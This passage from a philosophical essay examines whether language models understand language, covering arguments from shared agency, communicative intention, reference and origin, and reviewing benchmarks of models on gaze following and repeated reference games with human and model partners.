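The claim that understanding requires shared agency is doubtful as well. A spy who listens to enemy officers planning an attack may understand them perfectly while hoping that they fail. She has to work out what the officers know together, since they will leave much of it unsaid, but she shares no goal with them. Tomasello can reply that she could share goals with other people, and that she learned to talk by doing so. But that explains how she acquired language, and she does not seem to use her capacity for shared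 goals while she listens. She uses her ability to reason about other people's common ground.

The argument from agency therefore concerns only understanding what a speaker means on a particular occasion. A system with no goals might still infer from "Rex is a dog" that Rex was once a puppy.

The law has to deal with AI agents before philosophers agree about their goals. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. They propose treating such an agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, while attributing it to the people or companies the agent acts for. This is similar to Shea's position that an agent can act purposefully even though its purpose comes from somebody else.

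### The argument from communicative intention

Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that language models are not "attempting to communicate at all". For him, communication means getting a message across to someone in a particular situation, and producing sequences of words is only one way to do it. An agent may pursue a goal without trying to communicate in this sense.

He gives the example of a woman who arrives at a conference and sees a colleague across a crowded hall. The colleague waves, points to her own name badge and gestures through the crowd. The woman understands that she can pick up her badge over there. If she has already registered, she may smile and hold up her conference pack to thank the colleague and let her know not to worry. This works because both know that new arrivals have to register, that the colleague is trying to help, and that the crowd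 hides the registration desk. In an empty hall, where anyone could see the desk, the same gesture would seem like an officious order.

Chater's evidence about models is out of date. He discusses GPT-3, a 2020 model that answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Such answers are also poor evidence about intentions, since people can try very hard to communicate nonsense. His example of the woman and her colleague is more useful because it shows what trying to communicate involves. The woman responds even though she needs nothing from her colleague, because otherwise the colleague would go on gesturing. She is keeping track of whether they have understood each other.

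Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw a stronger conclusion from the lack of intentions. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words that someone produces on an occasion have a meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have these intentions and attitudes.
3. Therefore the words that language models produce have no meaning.

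Their main support for the claim about intentions comes from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret it differently.

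The meaning of many sentences without ambiguous words also depends on the speaker. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Sita means tall for a five-year-old, and false if she means tall for a human being. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most people will take "she" to be Maya. But if Sita has poor eyesight and can see distant things only with her red glasses, "she" may well be Sita.

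Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The sentence "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. So a speaker has to connect her words to one set of conventions. She cannot make them mean whatever she likes, because she needs reason to think her audience can follow her.

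The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are undemanding. They are implicit in how a speaker's thoughts lead to her words, so a small child can have them without any concept of meaning or convention. If Sita says "bat" because she has a thought containing her concept of the flying mammal, that is enough for her to mean the mammal. Tomasello's communicative intention is much more demanding, because it is aimed at a hearer's recognition. A model that met Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement could still fail Tomasello's.

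### Whether a model could have such intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, for several reasons, that models cannot have even implicit intentions. One reason is that a model splits text into tokens, which often do not correspond to words, and so loses information about which units have a meaning. But people who read English also take in letters, which have no meaning on their own, and work out the words from them, so the form in which a system receives text does not settle what it can recover from it.

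They also write that a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the network's initial vector for the word. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems gave "bank" one vector for both its river and money senses, and that engineers designed transformers partly to overcome this. A transformer's vector for "bat" will therefore be different after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket. If an implicit intention is an inner state that distinguishes the two meanings and leads to the words, this later vector is at least a candidate for one.

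A better objection is that a transformer can process images, brain scans or proteins equally well, and that nothing in its vectors marks the data as language. But the brain, too, receives only electrical pulses, with no label showing whether they came from the eye or the ear. In both cases, what matters is what the system has learned to do with its input. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models, inserted a model's own representation of a concept into its processing and found that this influenced the model's reports about its state. Fenoglio (2026) cites this work in *Asymmetric Communication* and stresses how unreliable the effect was. The experiment is some evidence that models have internal states that correspond to concepts and affect what they write.

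Hattiangadi and Schoubye then compare a model with Sita, a person giving directions. When somebody asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, wants to answer truthfully, and tells him to take the F train. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model has only learned which tokens tend to follow which, and that its training is entirely about predicting tokens. That was already a simplification for models trained on human feedback. It is a worse description of models that developers reward when their code runs, because that reward depends on what happens when a computer executes the code, not on which tokens people tend to write.

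Their objection about inconsistency is stronger. A model usually picks its next token partly at random, so it may give contradictory answers to the same question on different occasions, whereas any wording Sita chose would give the same directions. A model that contradicts itself about a train line has no settled belief about it, so it can hardly be expressing one. This objection applies only to questions on which a model contradicts itself, so it cannot show that everything a model writes is meaningless.

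### Words that refer through other people's use

Other philosophers reply that a word can refer to something regardless of what is in the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. When she tells her teacher this, her claim is false, because Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him.

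Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models are in the same position as Lucy. Models learn from text that contains "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". So if a model is part of a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano, the model's word "Peano" refers to him too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a remark by Saul Kripke, who helped found this approach to reference, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give that name to her pet aardvark, she is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would only have to be a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument either that models can have this intention or that they can't.

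The bat example is harder for them than the aardvark example. English speakers use "bat" for two things, so belonging to that community does not settle which one a speaker means. That must depend on something else, such as an intention, the conversation, or the state that led the model to choose the word. Their reply therefore works best for words such as "Peano" and is incomplete for words such as "bat".

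Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that theories of meaning built for humans may be wrong for machines. They propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. A person's information about Peano may be mostly false, but it is about Peano if he is its main source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad" although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer were the main source of the text about Muhammad, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection is weaker for transformers, because they use the surrounding text to help separate one Muhammad from another. Another objection is that a tree's rings are wide in some years because of heavy rain, yet the tree does not refer to rain. Cappelen and Dever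 have to explain why a model's words are about their causes when the tree's rings are not.

Grindrod first distinguishes the meaning of thoughts from the meaning of words. He considers a theory on which a system's thought is about something in the world only if the system has acquired a function involving that thing. A frog can mistake a speck of dirt for a fly because its eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that language models may gain such functions, for example when people reward them for true answers. Grindrod disagrees because he thinks a network's impressive abilities come mainly from pretraining, and it would be odd if a relatively marginal later stage determined whether the network means anything. This argument is now somewhat weaker, because training after pretraining is no longer marginal for models such as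 Anthropic's.

Grindrod nevertheless concludes that models use words meaningfully, because he thinks we should judge them by theories of words. He considers two such theories. The first is Ruth Millikan's, which holds that word forms have functions in something like the way hearts do. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains why animals have gone on having hearts. "Dog" has a function because people have kept copying the word for what it does for speakers and hearers, such as getting a hearer to think about dogs. A new use inherits this function if it is copied from earlier ones in the right way. A model's uses of "dog" come from people's uses, so on this theory they can have the same function even if the model thinks about nothing. The tree's rings, by contrast, are not copies of anything people have used to communicate about rain.

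Gareth Evans, whose theory of names Grindrod also applies, distinguished people who know the bearer of a name from people who have only picked up the name from others. Only the first group, the producers, keep the name tied to its bearer. On this view, models can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers, which puts them in the same group as Lucy and everyone who talks about Aristotle today.

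Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning although the machine has no intentions, and they argue that a model's outputs likewise have a meaning derived from human text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, but think it keeps its meaning only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model writes new sentences. To test whether a model preserves meaning, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the text stayed the same, a model trained on it would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the model must be insensitive to what the words mean.

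This test is less damaging than it looks. People often write "the dog barked" because dogs bark, so a language in which "dog" meant "teapot" would not show the same patterns unless teapots barked or "barked" also meant something else. If such a community did exist, Mandelkern and Linzen could say that a model trained on its text would be talking about teapots when it used the word "dog". On their view, the history of the words fixes their reference, so two identical models with different histories can refer to different things.

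These replies concern understanding in the sense of reference, and they make it plausible that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. They do not show that the model is trying to communicate anything with the name, and Grindrod explicitly sets aside the question of what speech acts a model performs. Tomasello's claim that language depends on communicative intentions could therefore be true of speakers even if a model's words refer.

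### The argument from origin

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument based on how models learn. They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. She doesn't notice as long as she only wants to chat. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

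The argument behind the story is this:

1. A system that learned only from text has had access only to the form of words, such as their spelling and order.
2. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside them.
3. A learner cannot find out about this relation from form alone.
4. Therefore a system that learned only from text has not learned what words mean.

The octopus argument does not apply directly to models that also learned from images and recordings, as many now do. It also depends on the octopus having read very little. The two islanders may never have mentioned bears, but a model trained on most of what people have published has seen a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence, and could give the islander useful advice. Bender and Koller could say that giving useful advice is not understanding, but then the octopus's failure to give it is not what shows that the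 octopus lacks understanding.

Grindrod argues against the claim that nothing about meaning can come from form. Statistical analysis often reveals variables that nobody recorded in the data. In 2013, researchers found that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", although nobody had marked the words as male or female. Other researchers train a small additional network to read off a particular feature of language from a model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors probably contain information about that feature. Using this method, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that the language model BERT encoded parts of speech and which expressions refer to the same thing.

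These findings are good evidence about relations between words. They bear on understanding in the sense of correct inference, and the argument from origin fails for understanding in that sense. Grindrod accepts that the findings do not by themselves answer the worry about reference. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably learn to continue this text very well, but its words would not be about anything.

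However, contact with the world through text may be enough for words to refer to things. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but we can talk about him because a chain of texts leads back to people who did. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model is connected to the city of Birmingham in the same way. People can also visit Birmingham, while a model trained only on text has just this kind of connection to everything. That is a large difference in the amount of contact, but it does not show that contact through text contributes nothing to reference.

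### A speaker made by accident

A more general reply to Bender and Koller distinguishes what it takes to acquire understanding from what it takes to have it. But the girl who learned chess from a book may be too easy a case, because knowing chess is just a matter of playing it well. To test the reply, we need a creature that has all of a speaker's abilities but no history.

In 1987, Donald Davidson described a thought experiment in which lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends in English and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought the copy would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them or encountered the things they are about.

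Putnam's earlier example is less useful here. An ant's trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence, but the ant can do nothing with the sentence, so both sides agree that it has not said anything. Davidson's copy, by contrast, can answer questions and correct misunderstandings.

Whether the copy of Davidson understands depends on the sense of the word. It can make inferences as well as Davidson could, so in that sense it understands "dog" as soon as it exists. It could also work out what people mean. If a stranger held a door open and nodded toward it, the copy would take this as an invitation. Its common ground with Davidson's old friends would be defective, because it would seem to remember dinners it never attended, but it could start to build common ground with anyone it met. The reply to Bender and Koller works for understanding in the sense of making inferences and in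 the sense of working out what people mean.

The argument from an exact copy of a speaker works less well for reference. An exact copy of a banknote is not a banknote, because it did not come from the mint. If reference is like this, the copied speaker's first use of "dog" refers to nothing, since no dog and no English speaker played any part in its ability to say the word. History would then be necessary for reference, not only a way of acquiring it. Anyone who finds this implausible can say that present abilities are enough for reference too.

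Neither answer gives much support to the argument against language models. If present abilities are enough, the origin of a model's abilities is irrelevant, and we should examine what it can do. If history matters, the model differs from the copy, because its use of "dog" came from millions of people who wrote about dogs, while the copy's came from lightning. A theory that denies reference to the copy because of its history may well grant reference to the model.

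A follower of Tomasello could insist that meaning requires a speaker to have once attended to things jointly with other people. But the case of the accidental speaker does not support this requirement. The accidental speaker seems to lack any connection to dogs or to English, and a child who learned the word "dog" by overhearing it would have that connection without any joint attention to a dog. So the claim that joint attention is necessary for meaning needs a separate argument.

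### Meaning on the reader's side

If a model's words have no meaning of their own, we have to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the meaning, which the two call "ersatz meaning." Someone who sees the ant's trail reads it as a sentence, pretending that an English speaker wrote it. In the same way, she takes "bat" in a chatbot's answer about flying mammals to refer to the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant, and she may gain true beliefs by doing so.

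Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, also locates meaning in the reader, but does not regard it as a pretence. He argues that conversations between people and language models are a new kind of communication in which only the human receiver judges whether an output is correct, only humans are accountable for it, and it has whatever standing people give it by using it. Fenoglio thinks these conditions would hold however capable the models became.

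His reasons come largely from Robert Brandom, who compares asserting something to making a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. A doctor who tells a patient that a rash is harmless commits herself to that claim. The patient can ask her why she thinks so, and she may lose her licence if she was careless. If a model produces the same sentence, nobody can hold the model to account. If a doctor then repeats the sentence to the patient, she makes the commitment, not the model.

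This describes responsibility well, but a speaker can mean something without being held responsible for it. Parents do not hold a two-year-old accountable for calling a fox a dog. They correct her, but developers correct models too. If being open to correction is enough to take part in the game, models already do so to some extent. If full accountability is required, the two-year-old does not take part either, although "doggie!" surely means something when she says it. Fenoglio could reply that people treat a child as someone who will become accountable. The difference would then depend on how people regard the child, and he accepts something close to this. He thinks taking part requires having a position in a human practice, so no test of a model's abilities could establish it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems such a position.

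The view is harder to defend when no person is reading. Suppose one software agent reports a fault in a program to a second agent, which finds and repairs the fault before any person sees the message. The second agent used the message to locate the fault, and the message could have been wrong. Fenoglio can reply that the standard of correctness still comes from the people who want the program to work. But people also set the standards for a human programmer's work, and nobody concludes that her messages to colleagues are meaningless until her employer reads them.

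Fenoglio's account and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's both concern what a model produces, but understanding also involves interpreting what others say. When a guest says "it's getting late" to a model, the guest has all the required intentions. The question is whether the model can work out that she wants to go home, which a human reader cannot do for it.

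## Tests of language models on gaze and common ground

To understand a guest who says "it's getting late", a host has to notice what the guest is attending to and remember what they both already know. Researchers have tested whether models can do either, mostly using vision-language models. New models appear every few months, so a score is hard to interpret without the model's name and date.

### Working out where someone is looking

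Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a man at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked models which one. In some of the 1,360 photographs he faced that object. In others he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to a different object. The scores below are for photographs in which he held his head however he liked. The 59 people who took the test saw a separate set of about equal difficulty.

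| Who answered | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

In a preliminary round, 94 of 111 models did not do reliably better than guessing. GPT-5.2, which Zhang and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, did little better than GPT-4o from 2024. When the man's head and eyes pointed at different objects, GPT-5.2 chose the one he was facing more often than the one he was looking at, and the direction of his eyes had almost no effect on its choices.

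Picture quality does not explain this, because people saw the same small images and sharper ones did not help GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely cause is training data, in which people mostly face what they are looking at. To test this, they further trained Gaze-LLE, a network built to find what people are looking at, on their own photographs. When head and eyes pointed at different objects, its accuracy rose from 16 to 34 per cent. That supports their explanation, but Gaze-LLE is not a language model, the photographs show only three people, and 34 per cent is still poor.

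Head direction is a good guide to what an adult means when she peers into a container, as in Baldwin's word-learning experiments. It fails when a speaker glances at the thing she means without turning her head.

Everyday scenes give more clues, such as what a person is doing. In May 2026, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues tested models on photographs and video frames of such scenes in *Eyes on VLM*. For gaze following, a model had to mark the point a given person was looking at. For social gaze, it had to judge whether one person was looking at another's face, whether two people were looking at each other, or whether they were sharing attention. The distance error in the table is a fraction of the picture's size.

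| Who answered | Distance error | Direction error | Shared attention score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.096 | 11.0° | Not tested |
| MTGS, a specialist gaze network | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on gaze | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.72 |

The human scores come from all the test pictures and the other scores from the first thousand, so the comparison is approximate. The shared attention score combines the proportion of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the proportion of real cases it finds. Half of the pairs were sharing attention, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.67, which makes Gemini's 0.73 a weak result. The models were better at judging whether two people were looking at each other, with ChatGPT-5.4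 Thinking scoring 0.88 and the specialist network 0.90.

The newest scores come from *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which compared 33 vision-language models on about 8,000 questions. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.77 out of 1, up from 0.54 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored about 0.64. A much smaller model that Tang and colleagues trained on some 300,000 gaze questions scored 0.85, but its training questions were of the same kinds as those in the test. It scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on questions about whether somebody was making eye contact with the person wearing the camera. There are no human scores for comparison.

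One kind of question in this test also bears on common ground. If somebody asks what the man in the suit is looking at, and the picture shows two men in suits, a good partner would notice that the question could refer to either man. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.05 out of 1 on recognising such questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.62, and the specially trained model scored 0.81.

Size alone does not seem to produce these skills. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that larger general-purpose models often wrongly claimed that a person was looking at something outside the picture. Training on gaze questions cut the distance error of Qwen3-VL-8B by 76 per cent. In everyday scenes, then, the gap between models and people seems to be due mostly to training. There is less evidence that training can teach a model to read the eyes when the head points elsewhere.

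### Why following a gaze is not yet joint attention

Chimpanzees also follow gaze, but Tomasello denies that they attend jointly to anything. Joint attention has to be mutual, and the man in the test photographs does not know that a model is working out what he is looking at.

Questions about social gaze don't test joint attention either, because the model judges two other people. This is also true of *CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although one of its tests is called "Joint Attention Estimation". The researchers recorded pairs of people cooking together in eye-tracking glasses. A model receives one picture from each cook's point of view and the last ten seconds of their talk. It has to name and outline the object both cooks are attending to, and say what drew their attention to it, such as a look or a remark. The tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash,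 performed poorly, but further training greatly improved an open model.

Gavryushin and colleagues define joint attention as synchronised focus on the same thing. Two strangers watching the same crane would meet this definition. Even a perfect score on their test would show only that a model can recognise when other people are attending to the same thing, as a guard watching a security camera can.

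To test whether a model can take part in joint attention, researchers would have to make it one of the two parties. Suppose a woman is repairing a boiler while a model watches through her phone's camera. If she looks at a valve and knows that the model can see it too, the model can say "turn that one". If she believes the camera is off, the model should describe the valve instead. Making this adjustment would require the model to take account of what she thinks it can see, which none of the gaze benchmarks requires.

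Failure on the gaze benchmarks is not decisive either, because joint attention does not have to be visual. Tests of common ground are more informative because a model can pass them without following anyone's gaze.

### The repeated reference game

The standard test of common ground is a game that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used in 1986. It works like this:

1. Two partners have the same set of figures in front of them. The figures have no standard names. Many experiments use tangrams, which are shapes made up of simple geometric pieces.
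2. One partner, the director, describes one of the figures.
3. The other, the matcher, picks the figure she thinks he means. In some versions she can ask questions first.
4. When they have gone through the whole set, they go through it again in a new order. Each pass is a round.

In the first round a director might say "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", and a few rounds later just "the dinosaur". The psychologists Susan Brennan and Clark call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners on what to call a thing. The short name works because both partners remember how they arrived at it and each can count on the other to remember.

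People who only listen to a conversation are at a disadvantage compared with those who take part. Michael Schober and Clark showed this in a 1989 experiment, which *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. Matchers who could talk to the director got almost everything right. People who heard every word but could not speak got about 80 per cent right in the first round and 90 per cent in the fourth. Those who began listening in the third round got about 70 per cent.

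Wang and colleagues then put models in the position of the overhearer. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, transcripts of ten pairs of students who had matched pictures of baskets and dogs over four rounds without mistakes. No model averaged more than 76.5 per cent in any round, and the models did not consistently improve as they read more rounds. Telling them the right answers after each round did not help. Part of their difficulty came from the length of the transcript, because GPT-4o scored 16 percentage points higher on the dogs when it received one description at a time. These are old models, and the human overhearers had different materials, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models compare with people.

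### People and models as partners

According to *TRACE* (2026), Zhao and Conwell had copies of five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play the game with one another in 2025. Human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds, but the pairs of models formed no comparable conventions.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (January 2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues tested every pairing of people and GPT-5.2 on a picture-matching task. In each pair, the director saw 12 pictures of baskets in a particular order, and the matcher had to pick them out of a larger set and put them in that order. The partners played four rounds and could write to each other as much as they liked.

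| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change from round to round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5 points |

In a task where a director described baskets to a matcher over several rounds, human pairs needed about 75 fewer words with each round. Pairs of models started with about three times as many words as human pairs and did not use fewer in later rounds. Human matchers would write "got it", whereas GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the director's whole description. One human pair could refer to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which makes sense only to someone who was there. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 as director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details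 to a description that had already worked. Some people who asked it to clarify seem to have given up.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no ability to build common ground. One reason for caution is that they ran it with reasoning switched off so that it would answer quickly. In a few further games with reasoning switched on, pairs of models no longer declined steadily and got more than 90 per cent right in the last round. Zeng and colleagues point out that these pairs did not steadily improve either, but their scores were already so close to 100 per cent that they had little room to. GPT-5.2 did much worse with a different model as its partner, ending between 8 and 63 per cent when paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

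A month later, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reported a different pattern with GPT-5 in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Each pair went through ten tangrams five times, and the partners swapped roles after every description. They could not discuss the descriptions, but after each one they learned whether the matcher had chosen correctly.

| Pair | Accuracy, first and last time through | Words per description, first and last time through |
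|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, then 93% | 20, then 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, then 99% | 58, then 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, then 70% | About 30 by the end |

The two copies of GPT-5 overtook the human pairs but kept writing long descriptions. People mostly compared the figures to things, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly listed their geometric parts. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst. When GPT-5 was the director and its partner was a person, it was no more likely to keep its wording after a success than after a failure, whereas a partner who is forming a pact keeps wording that worked.

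To test whether style was the problem, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to progressively shorten its descriptions. Its messages to people became as short as the messages people sent each other, and many of its partners thought it was a person. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 remained less accurate than human pairs, while two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were both brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions, which would make the ability to form conventions a property of the pair rather than of either partner alone.

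### Agreement without a shared history

Two copies of GPT-5 may use the same words for a figure because they have built up common ground, or because each would have described it that way to anyone. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) presents a way to distinguish these explanations. In the study, 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents played a tangram game and were compared with recordings of 42 human pairs. The agents found the right figure 95 per cent of the time and the people 99.8 per cent. Late in the game, the human pairs used about 30 per cent as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90 per cent. An agent's turn averaged about 59 words and a person's about 7.

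Wang and colleagues then built pseudo-pairs from the records. They took two pairs that had described the same figure at about the same stage of the game and compared what one partner said in the first pair with what the other partner said in the second. Both speakers had talked about the figure, but not with each other. If partners agree on words because of their shared history, pseudo-pairs should agree less than real pairs.

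Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording the partners shared were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs, whose members had not talked to each other. Among agents, there was no detectable difference, and about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair.

This is strong evidence against treating shared wording between models as a sign of common ground, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 cannot form pacts. Descriptions of 59 words are likely to share some wording with any other description of the same figure, so shared history can add little to the overlap. The agents also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions, because a session ended if a director gave away the target's label. They referred to each figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, though people were already shortening at the second mention.

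### Instructions and rewards

Researchers from the teams behind the January and February experiments worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 five-round games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of GPT-5.5. Some games used the January instructions to be informative but concise. The others, as in February, used explicit instructions to shorten descriptions with every round.

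With the general instruction, GPT-5.2 averaged about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and neither figure fell much over time. The explicit order to shorten cut these averages by 63 and 76 per cent. By the last round, GPT-5.5 was describing all 12 baskets in 33 words, with names like "tall cylinder", and got 97.5 per cent right. Both models could shorten their descriptions, but the general instruction was not enough to make them do so. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as answer format, so the order to shorten may not account for the whole difference.

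People shorten their descriptions when they can because talking takes effort. A model has no such reason to be brief unless developers add one, so long descriptions are not in themselves evidence that it has lost track of what its partner knows. They do take the partner more effort to read, though, and a considerate speaker would shorten them for her sake.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, added a cost in training. They simulated games in which one copy of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, described pictures and another guessed. At each turn the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed from each. The preferred candidate was the shortest one that led to a correct guess:

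t* = argmin |u(t)|, over all candidates t for which the guess was correct

Here |u(t)| is the number of words in the description. Training then made the speaker more likely to produce the preferred description than descriptions that were longer or had led to a wrong guess.

Vaduguru and colleagues then had the trained speaker play with people, who saw four pictures and heard about each five times. With photographs, the speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter over the game while listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. Listeners also responded faster to this speaker than to models without the training. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages grew 7 per cent longer. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

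The training included no examples of people forming conventions, and it never rewarded a speaker for using fewer words than in an earlier round. It only compared descriptions of the same picture at the same moment. A two-word description tends to fail the first time and succeed once the listener has seen what it refers to, so being both brief and successful requires shorter descriptions as the game goes on. Some of the human speakers in the experiment did not shorten their descriptions either.

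### Capacity or training

Most of this evidence suggests that models fall short because of their training and instructions. GPT-5.5 shortened its descriptions when told to, and Gemma learned to do so from a reward based only on success and length. The January finding that pairs of GPT-5.2 became less accurate also depended on the set-up. The models in that experiment did not see the pictures from earlier rounds again. In the June experiment they did, and pairs of GPT-5.2 stayed accurate under both kinds of instruction.

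The difficulty people and models have communicating seems to come from more than the length of messages, since it persisted when GPT-5 wrote as briefly as a person. But this may also depend on training. Gemma at first could not describe tangram figures distinctly, so Vaduguru and colleagues had to train its image-processing component on people's descriptions before they could train the model on tangrams. People then understood its descriptions better and better, which fits Jones and colleagues' suggestion that partners must first see the figures in similar ways.

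It is less clear whether Gemma keeps track of what its listener has learned or simply drops words from any description that has worked before. Researchers could test this by replacing the listener halfway through the game and telling the speaker. A person would go back to fuller descriptions for the newcomer, because they had agreed on the shorter ones with someone else. Vaduguru and colleagues' games do not answer the question, since each listener stayed for a whole game.

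### What the scores show about understanding

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, write that researchers who say a model can reason about other minds may mean either that it gives the answers people give or that it reaches them by the same computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a mark on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the mark. An engineer could build a robot that passes the test without recognising itself, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot.

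A model that shortens its descriptions because it was instructed to is a little like the robot. But the same doubt applies to people. Jones and colleagues mention theories that people converge on words through simple mechanisms, such as a tendency to repeat what they have just heard. They write that when two copies of GPT-5 agree on names, either models can reason about a partner's mind in the way some theorists think conventions require, or conventions do not require it.

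The criterion of common ground taken from Tomasello's account requires a speaker to treat a partner who shares some history with it differently from one who doesn't. GPT-5's descriptions in the pseudo-pair experiment are no evidence that it met this criterion, because its wording overlapped as much with that of agents it had never played with as with its partner's. A model that passed the test with the replaced listener would meet the criterion, at least in this game, even if it kept track of the listener in a way that no human does. It would be able to work out what to say to a particular person on a particular occasion, which is close to what Tomasello means by understanding. The test would not show whether the model wanted to be understood.

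Failures are harder to interpret because they don't last. On the same test, the distance error in gaze following fell from 0.237 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.131 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and the newest model in the reference games was GPT-5.5. A failure would show that models lack a capacity only if it persisted despite better instructions, a fuller record of earlier rounds and further training. The difficulty between people and GPT-5 has so far persisted despite better instructions, but the results with Gemma suggest that training would reduce it.

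## Applying the standards set for apes to language models

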